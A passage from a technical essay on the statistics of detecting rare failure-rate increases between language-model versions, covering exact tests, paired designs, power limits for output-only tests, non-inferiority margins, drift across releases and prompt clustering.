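The formula assumes that the observed difference roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a sample contains only a few failures. In that case, the developer can use an exact test, which is based on how the total number of failures in the two samples, treated as fixed, divides between the versions.

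If both versions fail at the same rate, each failure has the same chance of having come from the new version's sample:

π = n_new / (n_new + n_old)

Out of T failures in total, the probability that k or more came from the new version is

P = Σ (j = k to T) C(T, j) × π^j × (1 − π)^(T − j)

Statisticians call this probability the p-value. If it is 5% or less, the developer can report a statistically significant rise. Fisher's exact test, which most statistical software includes, is nearly the same calculation, but it corrects for the fact that a conversation can fail only once. When failures are rare, the two methods give almost identical p-values.

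When the old sample contains no failures, the sum reduces to π^k, and π is one half if the samples are of equal size. Four new failures then give a p-value of 6.25%, which is too high, and five give 3.1%, so the developer needs at least five failures from the new version to report a regression. If the new version fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 50,000 would contain five failures on average, but it would contain five or more only 56% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires an average of 6.7 failures, or about 67,000 conversations per version.

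A larger sample from the old version reduces the number of new failures needed. With the 300,000 clean conversations from the old version and 30,000 from the new one, π is 1/11. A single failure gives a p-value of 9.1%, and two give 0.8%, so two are enough. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the new sample has an 80% chance of containing at least two. The developer gets the same power as before with fewer than half as many new conversations.

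The table shows how many failures the new sample must contain for significance at the 5% level.

| Failures in the old sample | Samples of equal size | Old sample ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 |

Because failures come in whole numbers, a larger new sample can have less power. If 300,000 conversations with the old version contain no failures, one failure in the new sample is significant as long as that sample has no more than 15,789 conversations. At that size, the test has 79% power against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At 16,000 conversations, the developer needs two failures for a significant result, and power drops to 48%. Power doesn't return to 80% until the new sample reaches about 30,000 conversations.

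The 5% false-alarm rate applies across repetitions of the whole comparison, including the old sample. Once the developer knows that the old sample is clean, the risk of a false alarm can be higher than 5%. Suppose the old version's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, about the highest rate consistent with its clean sample, and the update changes nothing. A sample of 15,789 new conversations then has a 15% chance of containing a failure and causing a false alarm. With 30,000 conversations and a threshold of two failures, the chance is only 3.7%, so the larger sample is worth collecting.

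The comparison and the release condition can also give conflicting results. Under the sampling plan that allows two failures in about 63,000 conversations, an update that fails exactly twice passes. But if the old version had no failures in 300,000 conversations, comparing the two versions gives a p-value of 3%. The developer would then have good evidence that the update meets its own standard and also that it is worse than the old version. Whether such a small rise should delay the release depends on the margin. A rise that is not significant does not prove that the versions are equally good.

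### Old logs as a comparison sample

The two-failure threshold relies on the 300,000 old conversations being comparable with the new ones in everything except the model. Logs from ordinary use are often not comparable in this way. Users may have asked for different things then, and the system prompt, tools or grader may have changed since.

A change in configuration alone can make the same model look like a different one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, 2026) tested whether a reseller of model access is serving the model it advertises. Their method compares the reseller's answers with stored answers from a trusted source, much as the developer would compare a new version with old logs. When they overrode the requested configuration, the test could report a mismatch even though the model was the same. Minor changes were enough to cause this for some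 models, while others were less sensitive.

Grading can move the results even more. In a small study in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same outputs from one model while varying only the rule for extracting the final answer. Changing the rule raised measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the developer's graders have become stricter since they checked the old logs, they may now find false claims they would have passed before.

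The developer can guard against this by rerunning the old version alongside the new one, with the same test setup and graders. Suppose something in the setup, such as a tool that often times out, causes false claims in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with either version. A rerun of 30,000 conversations with the old version would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, which would be a sign that the old logs are not a fair comparison. If the rerun has no failures, combining it with the logs is easier to defend. A developer that distrusts the logs and uses only fresh samples of equal size again needs about 67,000 conversations per version.

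### Running both versions on the same prompts

If the developer plans to rerun the old version anyway, it can give both versions the same prompts. Each prompt then produces a pair of verdicts, as in the earlier table of 1,000 invented results.

Quinn McNemar published a test for such pairs in 1947. It ignores prompts on which both versions pass or both fail, because they don't show which version is worse. It uses only b, the number of prompts that fail only with the new version, and c, the number that fail only with the old one. If the two failure rates are equal, a prompt with differing verdicts is equally likely to fall in either group, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The invented table has 15 prompts in each group. The chance of 15 or more heads in 30 tosses (the p-value) is 57%, so the table gives no sign of a rise in the failure rate. With b = 15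 and c = 5, the p-value would have been 2.1%.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided version of this test to check whether methods that make a language model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. One such method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. For Llama-3.1 8B, they ran 25,282 benchmark questions through the original model and each modified version at temperature zero.

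One modification, which stored the model's working memory at lower precision, reduced accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. The two versions received different verdicts on 9.0% of the questions. Only the original was right on about 1,240 of these, and only the modified model on about 1,040. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 attempts. Another modification changed almost as many verdicts, 8.7%, but the changes cancelled out and accuracy didn't fall. The researchers also tried four changes that should have had no effect, such as running the same command again or using different hardware. These still changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts, and the tests correctly flagged none of them. The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has become worse, because it ignores the direction of the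 changes.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's headline result, that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points. This result comes from a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B. The researchers combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and they flag a model if any of the three is below 5%. As they acknowledge, this rule only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, though the rate was lower in their simulations. A standard correction to keep the overall rate to 5% would require a p-value below 1.7%, and none of the three is that low.

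### When pairing saves samples

Pairing can greatly reduce the sample needed to compare accuracy. Kübler and colleagues calculated that if both models answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, treating the results as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. An unpaired comparison would then need about five times as many questions. Singh estimated the reduction from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks.

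For rare failures the saving is usually much smaller. To see why, score each prompt +1 if only the new version fails, −1 if only the old version fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the failure rates. If P_b and P_c are the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement, the variance of the score is

P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²

The squared term is negligible when failures are rare, which leaves P_b + P_c, the discordance. Now let P_both be the probability that both versions fail on the same prompt. The new version's failures consist of those it shares with the old version and those it doesn't, so P_b = p_new − P_both, and likewise P_c = p_old − P_both. The discordance is therefore

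p_old + p_new − 2 × P_both

With independent samples, the per-prompt variance of the difference between versions is almost exactly p_old + p_new. Pairing subtracts 2 × P_both, so it helps only to the extent that the same prompts fail in both versions.

For the rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, suppose the new version fails on every prompt that the old version failed on and on an equal number of others. P_both is then 1 in 10,000, the discordance falls from 3 to 1 in 10,000, and the formula gives about 62,000 shared prompts instead of 185,000. If the new version repeats only half of the old failures, the test needs about 124,000 shared prompts. If the failures overlap no more than chance would produce, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

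The overlap depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Pairing works well if a few prompts always fail in both versions, but saves almost nothing if every prompt has the same small chance of failing. Even moderate concentration saves little. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is risky, and the old version fails on 10% of attempts at those prompts and the new version on 20%. The overall rates are again 1 and 2 in 10,000, but both versions fail on only 2 in 100,000 prompts, so the requirement falls by 13%, to about 161,000.

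For a behaviour the old version never showed, p_old is zero, so P_both is also zero and pairing has no effect on the variance. The developer needs five failures from the new version in the paired test, as it did with independent samples of equal size. Pairing can reduce power if it leads the developer to discard data. If the developer replays 30,000 of the old prompts and applies McNemar's test only to those pairs, an update that fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations has an 18% chance of producing the five failures. If the developer instead compared the same 30,000 new conversations with all 300,000 old ones, it would need only two failures and have 80% power.

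Shared prompts are still worth using in a fresh comparison, because they rule out a difference in prompts as the explanation for a difference in failures. Another technique from accuracy testing, removing questions whose verdict is unlikely to change, doesn't carry over. Kübler and colleagues, who recommend it, ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those whose verdict never varied. This cut the benchmark almost in half while keeping more than 85% of the verdict changes that two modifications caused. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, practically every prompt would pass all ten times, so dropping those prompts would leave almost none on which to look for a new behaviour.

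### A limit on every test that reads only outputs

There is a limit to how much a better statistic can reduce these numbers, and the proof is short.

Suppose the new version produces exactly the same distribution of outputs as the old one, except that with probability ε per draw it does something else. The "something else" can be anything, including behaviour that nobody has thought of. In n draws, the chance that the exception never occurs is (1 − ε)^n. When it never occurs, the sample has the same distribution as a sample from the old version. A test with a false-alarm probability of at most α therefore reports a difference with probability at most α. When the exception does occur, the test reports a difference with probability at most 1. Adding the two cases gives

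power ≤ α × (1 − ε)^n + 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^n

With 1,000 draws, an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% false-alarm probability, the last expression is 14.5%. No method of analysing the 1,000 outputs can have more power than this, however many samples the developer has from the old version. The table uses the first expression, which gives a slightly tighter limit, with α at 5%.

| Draws from the new version | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 |
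|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 26% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 14% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14% |

A test with power near 5% is little better than ignoring the data and reporting a regression at random one time in twenty.

Any test needs at least 15,600 draws from the new version to reach 80% power against an ε of 1 in 10,000. Simply counting failures comes close to this limit. With 300,000 clean old conversations and 15,789 new ones, a single failure among the new ones was significant, and the count had 79% power, about one percentage point below the limit for any test. A developer that can reliably recognise the failure therefore has little to gain from more elaborate statistics.

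The limit also holds for versions that differ in more complicated ways, if ε is the total variation distance between their output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. Two such versions can always be simulated together so that they give the same output with probability 1 − ε on each draw, and the same argument then applies.

The proof covers tests that only read sampled outputs. The limit doesn't apply to a developer who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, because those probabilities contain more information than a sample does. ε also depends on the prompts, so the same number of draws gives more power on difficult prompts that make the exception more common.

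### What general tests of difference can detect

Some tests check for any difference between two models' outputs, without needing a definition of failure. They are attractive for regression testing because they might catch behaviour that no grader covers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an early example for language models, a test for customers of companies that host models. Such a company might run a cheaper, quantized copy of a model without telling anyone. The customer collects answers from the company's service and from a trusted copy, and tests whether both sets came from the same distribution.

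The method measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. If the two models are the same, answers to a prompt should be as similar between models as within each model. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the average similarity within models exceeds the average similarity between them. The researchers simulated how large this gap would be if the models were identical, and reported a difference when the observed gap exceeded 95% of the simulated gaps.

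Their main experiments used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten samples per prompt, or 250 from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks (statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It detected additional training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. When they applied the test to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11.

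These results look strong for so few samples, but they concern changes that affect nearly every answer. If an update differs from the old version only once in 10,000 draws, a test with 250 draws has at most about 7% power. If the update had introduced a harmful behaviour at that rate, the test would have been only slightly more likely to flag it than if the behaviour were absent.

Power can also fall well below the limit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on a service that sent some requests to a quantized copy and the rest to the original. When the quantized copy answered 20% of requests, power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. The limit doesn't explain this, because at a 20% share it would be above 99% even with one draw from each of their 25 prompts. Power was probably low because the quantized copy's answers closely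 resembled the original's, which made the true distance between the two distributions much smaller than 20%.

Later methods need fewer or cheaper queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that makes one call per prompt and works on requests like those of ordinary users. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that a substitute model answered, and adjusts the number of queries to the service being tested. Miao and colleagues used only five prompts, each asking the model to choose from a short list of options such as numbers or colours. Models tend to choose different options, so 50 answers to each prompt, 250 in all, were enough to tell most of their 16 models apart. For the four models they examined in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per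 run.

The same limit applies to those 250 requests as to the earlier 250. A list of favourite colours also would not show an occasional false claim about a tool, because the prompts give the model no tools and no reason to mention any.

A further difficulty with using such tests on an update is that the developer already knows the two distributions differ, because it changed the model in order to change its outputs. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code altered its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect. Almost any planned update would probably be detectable too, whether it made the model more or less honest about its tools. A general test is useful for checking that a supposedly unchanged model is unchanged, for example after a move to new servers. To make the test sensitive to a particular harm, the developer has to choose what it compares.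 Gao and colleagues note that the similarity measure can be replaced by an indicator of whether an answer passes an automatic check. The test then responds only to differences in the pass rate, so the developer is again comparing two failure rates and needs the same sample sizes as before.

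## Showing that any increase is smaller than a stated margin

A comparison may show no significant rise in failures only because it included too few conversations. Suppose the old version never makes a false claim about a tool and the new one does so in 1 in 10,000 conversations, which is too often for release. The exact test detects a rise only if the new version fails at least five times. It therefore misses the rise 99.6% of the time with 10,000 conversations from each version, and 82% of the time with 30,000. If a developer released every update that showed no significant difference, collecting less data would increase the chance of releasing a bad one.

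If the old version has no failures in 10,000 conversations and the new version has one in 10,000, the difference is far from significant. But the upper confidence bound on the new version's failure rate is 4.7 in 10,000, so the true rate could be nearly five times the limit.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an update. The first releases it unless the data show that it is worse by more than a set tolerance. The second releases it only if the data show that any decline is smaller than the tolerance. In the paper's worked example, an update lowers a score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The first rule releases this update 55.8% of the time and the second 0.08% of the time.

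They also simulated updates that must not get worse on any of several groups of tasks. One group declined by 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.020, with 512 test items per group. With a single group, the first rule released the update in 92.7% of trials and the second in 2.9%. With 32 groups, the first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The first rule's rate rose because it required stronger evidence of harm in each group to correct for testing 32 of them. The update was only just over the tolerance, where the first rule is designed to release about 95% of updates, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. The worked example is a better argument against the first rule because the harm there is four times the tolerance.

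### The hypotheses and how to test them

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptable and asks the data to disprove it. With a margin m, the largest increase the developer will accept, the two hypotheses are

H₀: p_new − p_old ≥ m  (the increase is at least the margin)

H₁: p_new − p_old < m  (the increase is smaller than the margin)

Too little data now counts against the update, because a small sample can't rule out H₀. If k_old and k_new are the failures in two samples of n conversations each, and failures are rare, the simplest version of the test passes the update when

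(k_new − k_old)/n + 1.645 × √(k_new + k_old)/n < m

The left side is a 95% upper confidence bound on the increase. With 124,000 conversations per version and a margin of 1 in 10,000, an update passes with up to 15 failures if the old version had 12. With 16 failures, the bound is just above the margin, so the update does not pass.

An equivalence test also rules out a large decrease. Its null hypothesis is that the failure rates differ by m or more in either direction. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes as shifting the burden of proof. One test is against an increase of m or more, the other is against a decrease of m or more, and the developer can claim equivalence only if both reject at the 5% level. Neither test needs a stricter level, because the true difference can't be both at least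 m and at most −m.

TOST can also be done with a confidence interval. It succeeds at the 5% level when the 90% interval for the difference, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies entirely between −m and m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses a stricter 95% interval, which limits each error to 2.5%. For non-inferiority, only one end of the interval matters. With failure rates, the interval has to stay below m. The guide instead requires it to stay above −m because it measures performance, where higher is better.

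A difference between two versions can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, tested whether each model's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than 10 percentage points. On puzzles matched across the languages, four of 12 models showed a significant difference, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points and all 12 passed the equivalence test. With a large enough sample, almost any difference becomes significant, so the developer needs the margin to decide whether the difference matters.

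Careless testing is more dangerous here than in a search for differences. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, says a trial lacks assay sensitivity if it could not have distinguished a working treatment from a useless one. Such a trial will usually fail to show that a new drug is better, but it may well show that the drug is "not inferior". Similarly, a grader that misses every false claim would find no failures in either version, and the update would pass. Mixing up the groups has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A routing fault that sent some of the new version's test conversations to the old version would also hide part of a regression.

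### Choosing the margin

Whether two models count as equivalent depends on the margin. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had people rate how closely ten models' answers matched expert answers. Eight of the models had similar scores. All 28 pairs of these eight counted as equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 did with a margin of 3 points. The developer should therefore fix the margin before testing, along with its other choices.

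*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises two principles that drug regulators use to set a margin. The first is that the new drug should keep a share of the established drug's benefit, typically at least half. The second is that the margin should be the smallest loss that would matter to patients. Regulators apply whichever principle gives the narrower margin. The second carries over directly to harmful behaviour, where the developer can derive the margin from daily use in the same way it derives the tolerable rate.

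The developer can also report the smallest margin that the data would have supported. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a different kind of measurement, so that readers can see how tightly the experiment limits the effect, not only whether it clears one chosen threshold. For failure rates in a non-inferiority test, the smallest margin is the upper bound on the increase. If each version fails 12 times in 124,000 conversations, that bound is about 0.65 in 10,000. Readers can compare it with the increase they would accept, but the developer still needs to set its own margin in advance to make the release decision.

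### Why a one-sided test usually suits harm

An update should not fail a safety test for making fewer false claims than the old version. This can happen with an equivalence test but not with a non-inferiority test.

Testing the second side also requires more samples. Even if the two versions have the same failure rate, an equivalence test can fail either of its two one-sided tests. To pass both 80% of the time, it has to pass each one 90% of the time, which replaces 0.842 in the sample-size formula with 1.282. With both failure rates at 1 in 10,000 and a margin of 1 in 10,000, the requirement rises from about 124,000 conversations per version to about 171,000. The extra conversations add little here, because they are needed only to rule out a decrease as large as the margin, which would mean that the new version never fails.

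A decrease in the failure rate is sometimes a warning. A developer that moves an unchanged model to new servers expects the same rate, and a sharp fall could mean that the tools have stopped loading, so the assistant now rarely has reason to make claims about them. An equivalence test is the right choice for this kind of check.

### An absolute increase or a ratio

The margin so far has been absolute, a number of additional failures per conversation. A developer could instead limit the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one, for instance by requiring that the update not double the old rate. The two kinds of margin need quite different samples, even when the old rate is 1 in 10,000 and both adding 1 in 10,000 and doubling lead to 2 in 10,000.

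For an absolute margin, the number of conversations per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)] / (m − (p_new − p_old))²

This formula differs from the one for detecting a rise only in its denominator. The sample size now depends on the gap between the true increase and the margin, so testing an update that is slightly worse than the old version takes more data than testing one that is equally good. With both rates and m at 1 in 10,000, n is about 124,000.

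For a ratio, the calculation uses logarithms, because the logarithm of an observed ratio varies in a more regular way than the ratio does. If R is the largest acceptable ratio and the two versions fail equally often, at a low rate p, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2/p) / (ln R)²

Ruling out a doubling takes about 257,000 conversations per version, roughly twice as many as the test against an absolute margin. The ratio test needs more because its limit is twice the old version's rate, so any error in measuring that rate is doubled too.

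Both formulas rely on a bell curve, which only roughly approximates counts of a dozen failures. Summing the exact probabilities of every pair of counts shows that the absolute test with 124,000 conversations per version does pass an equally good update 80% of the time. But it also passes an update that raises the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 about 5.6% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%. If the old version never fails and the new one fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the test passes the update 7.3% of the time. A more careful test, which estimates the uncertainty by assuming the increase equals the margin, brings the error closer to 5% and needs about 140,000 conversations per version.

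For the ratio, the exact test is again based on how the failures divide between the versions. If the new version failed exactly twice as often, two-thirds of all failures would come from it. With 60 failures across both versions, the developer can rule out a doubling if at most 33 come from the new version. Because failures come in whole numbers, this test needs about 295,000 conversations per version for 80% power. With 257,000, its power is about 75%.

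When the margin is a ratio, it determines how many failures the developer needs to see, however many conversations that takes. Ruling out a doubling takes about 30 failures from each version by the exact test, or 26 by the formula. A smaller ratio takes more failures. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents and valves from different manufacturers often allowed ratios above 1.5. By the formula, ruling out a ratio of 1.5 takes about 75 failures from each version, or 752,000 conversations with each at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

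The table shows how many conversations are needed for an update with the same failure rate as the previous version to pass at least 80% of the time. The last two absolute figures come from the exact plans for bounding the new version's rate.

| Failure rate of both versions | To rule out an added 1 in 10,000 | To rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.24 million per version | 25,700 per version |
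| 1 in 10,000 | 124,000 per version | 257,000 per version |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47,440 from the new version only | 2.57 million per version |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 29,960 from the new version only | 25.7 million per version |

The last two rows need no sample from the old version. Its failure rate can't be below zero, so the increase can't be larger than the new version's rate. In the invented example, the 29,956 clean conversations that show the new version's rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore also show that the increase is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that the increase is below 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 clean conversations. The 300,000 old conversations don't reduce that number, because the old rate might be zero.

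A ratio margin can't be used in this example. Because the old version had no failures, the observed ratio is either infinite or zero divided by zero. No number of new conversations can put an upper limit on the true ratio, because the old rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Even if the old rate were known to be 1 in 100 million, an update that failed in 2 of every 100 million conversations would not pass a test with a ratio margin, though it would add only about one failure every three months to a service with a million conversations a day.

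An absolute margin can allow a large relative increase when the behaviour is rare. If the old rate is 1 in a million, a margin of 1 in 10,000 lets the rate grow about a hundredfold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each failure does. Ratio margins make more sense for behaviour that is already fairly common, where both versions produce enough failures to measure the ratio.

### What published claims of equivalence leave out

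Developers often claim that compressed language models perform as well as the originals, so there are many equivalence claims to examine. Singh audited 17 from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, 16 of which met the audit's rules. None of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave the measured result itself as the number. None published item-by-item results for the benchmarks behind its claim, so outsiders couldn't test for equivalence either.

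Ten of the 11 claims that Singh could assess were based on more items than the audit required for a margin of 2 percentage points. Most of these evaluations could therefore have supported a precise claim, and the missing margin is mainly a problem of reporting. The sample of 16 is too small and too selective to show how common the problem is.

In the 1,707 published comparisons that Singh used to measure the benefit of pairing, the median discordance (the share of questions that only one of the two models got right) was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. About 71% of all the comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 percentage points.

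From these discordance rates, Singh worked out how many questions a paired equivalence test needs. The formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordance / m²

and Singh describes the result as the number for 80% power when the models are equally accurate. For an equivalence test that isn't right. The value 0.842 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of succeeding. If the true difference is zero, the interval can extend past the margin at either end, with a 20% chance at each, so both tests succeed only about 60% of the time. The appendix that derives the formula explains the choice of 1.645 but doesn't discuss 0.842. The published counts are correct for a non-inferiority test, and an equivalence test needs about 39% more.

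| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions in Singh's table, margin of 2 points | Questions for 80% power in an equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

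The correction changes one result of the audit. The claim that fell short came from the paper on GPTQ, a method for quantizing models. That paper used 1,838 questions but doesn't report its discordance, so Singh called the verdict uncertain: at the lower end of the likely discordance range, the claim would have needed only 1,364 questions. The corrected formula raises that minimum to about 1,890, so the claim falls short across the whole range.

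Even the larger counts assume that the two models are equally accurate. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point separates the true difference from the 2-point margin, so a non-inferiority test needs four times as many questions. Singh gives the same warning and treats the table as a lower limit.

These sample sizes are for accuracy and don't apply to rare harms. A margin of 2 percentage points is 200 failures in 10,000 conversations, so an update that raised the rate of false claims from 1 to 150 in 10,000 would count as equivalent. The formula still applies, and it shows why rare harms need much larger samples. If both versions fail in 1 in 10,000 conversations and never on the same prompt, discordance is 2 in 10,000. That is 600 times lower than the 12% in Singh's data and reduces the sample by the same factor. But a margin of 1 in 10,000 is 200 times narrower than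 2 points, and because the formula squares the margin, this multiplies the sample by 40,000. Together, these changes raise the required sample from 1,855 questions to about 124,000 conversations.

Zhang and colleagues tested model updates against a stated margin, but their samples were too small for any update to pass. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested updates with a tolerance of 3 percentage points on 35 to 37 images of each digit. Every update failed, including one series that had improved average accuracy. By their formula, the uncertainty allowance for a sample of 36 is about 41 points, so an update would have had to gain about 38 points on every digit to pass. This was impossible because the old networks were already about 95% accurate.

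### How small increases add up across releases

A non-inferiority test compares an update with the version before it, and each release then becomes the standard for the next. If ten releases each add just under 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, and every one passes with a margin of 1 in 10,000, the last version's failure rate is nearly 1 in 1,000 higher than the first's. If the first failed in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day goes from 100 failures a day to almost 1,100. Increases within a ratio margin compound, so ten increases of just under 50% each multiply the failure rate by almost 58.

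Clinical researchers call this biocreep, a cycle in which a slightly worse treatment becomes the comparison for the next trial. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for it in 63 completed trials with published results. They found that the new treatments were slightly better on average, which suggests that medicine as a whole isn't getting worse. Beryl and Vach still warn that some truly worse treatments may win approval. The average offers little reassurance to developers of language models, because a drug company tests a drug it expects to work on the condition in question, whereas a developer may update a model to improve its coding and accidentally affect its honesty about tools.

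Ten updates in a row that each add exactly the margin are very unlikely to all pass, because each passes at most about 5% of the time. A series of smaller increases is the greater risk. With 124,000 conversations per version and an old rate of 1 in 10,000, an update that adds half the margin passes about 30% of the time. With 620,000 conversations per version, it passes about 80% of the time, because the test is then precise enough to show that the increase is below the margin. Larger samples therefore make it easier for the rate to drift upward through repeated small increases.

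Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. They measured each model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. Every proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up well below their starting values.

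Comparing every release with one fixed reference version keeps the total increase below a single margin, however many releases there are. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as well as a cumulative budget, in which all releases share one total tolerance. The budget requires large samples. To keep ten releases within a total increase of 1 in 10,000, the developer could give each a margin of 1 in 100,000, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 each test would then need about 12.4 million conversations per version.

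A test against a fixed reference needs fewer conversations at first, but more as successive versions use up the margin. Suppose the reference fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the current version in 1.6 in 10,000, which leaves 0.4 in 10,000 of the margin. An update that doesn't change the failure rate then needs about a million conversations per version to pass 80% of the time, up from 124,000 when the current version matched the reference. The developer also has to keep the reference running with the current tools and prompts, or rely on saved conversations that become less comparable with each change to the product.

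The reference can also become too lenient. If it failed in 5 of every 10,000 conversations and later versions failed in only 1, a test against the reference alone would let the rate climb back to almost 6. Feng and colleagues found this problem in a second simulation, in which the proposed models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. Of the rules they highlight there, comparing only with the original model gave the worst results, because it approved almost any model that was no worse than the original. Comparing only with the last approved version did best, although it had failed in the first simulation. They recommend requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version. This rule avoided the drift in the first simulation and kept performance generally rising in the second. For rare failures, a developer could test against both the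 original and the best version so far, but this would require a third large sample.

The developer in the invented example has a simpler protection against drift, which is a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 for every release. The limit doesn't rise when the previous version gets worse, so the rate can't climb to 1 in 1,000 over ten releases that each meet it. Checking the limit takes tens of thousands of conversations with the new version and doesn't require testing an old one. Drift is a greater danger for behaviours with no such limit, where "no worse than the last version" is the only standard.

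## Choosing between more prompts and more samples per prompt

The sample sizes so far assume a new prompt for every sample. A developer may have only a few hundred prompts, perhaps because each needs its own files and working tools, and sample each one many times. How much the repeated samples increase the test's power depends on how much the failure rate varies between prompts.

### Variation between prompts and within them

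Let p_i be the probability that prompt i produces a failure. The overall failure rate p is the average of p_i over the prompts that users send. Suppose the developer draws J prompts at random and samples m answers to each, so that n = J × m. (In this section m is the number of answers per prompt, not the margin.) The share of failures among the n answers estimates p, with variance

B/J + W/(J × m)

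B is the variance of p_i between prompts. W is the average of p_i × (1 − p_i), the variance from random token choice on a fixed prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls B data noise and W prediction noise. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

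B and W always add up to p × (1 − p). The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the share of this total that lies between prompts:

ρ = B / [p × (1 − p)]

It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. Substituting ρ into the variance gives

[p × (1 − p) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repeating prompts increases the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with a ρ of 0.1, ten answers per cluster give a design effect of 1.9, while 25 answers give 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of n. The same formula applies to prompts written from a common template, with the template as the cluster.

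If a randomly drawn prompt has failed once, the probability that it fails again on the next attempt is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when failures are rare.

### Four ways to spend 30,000 draws

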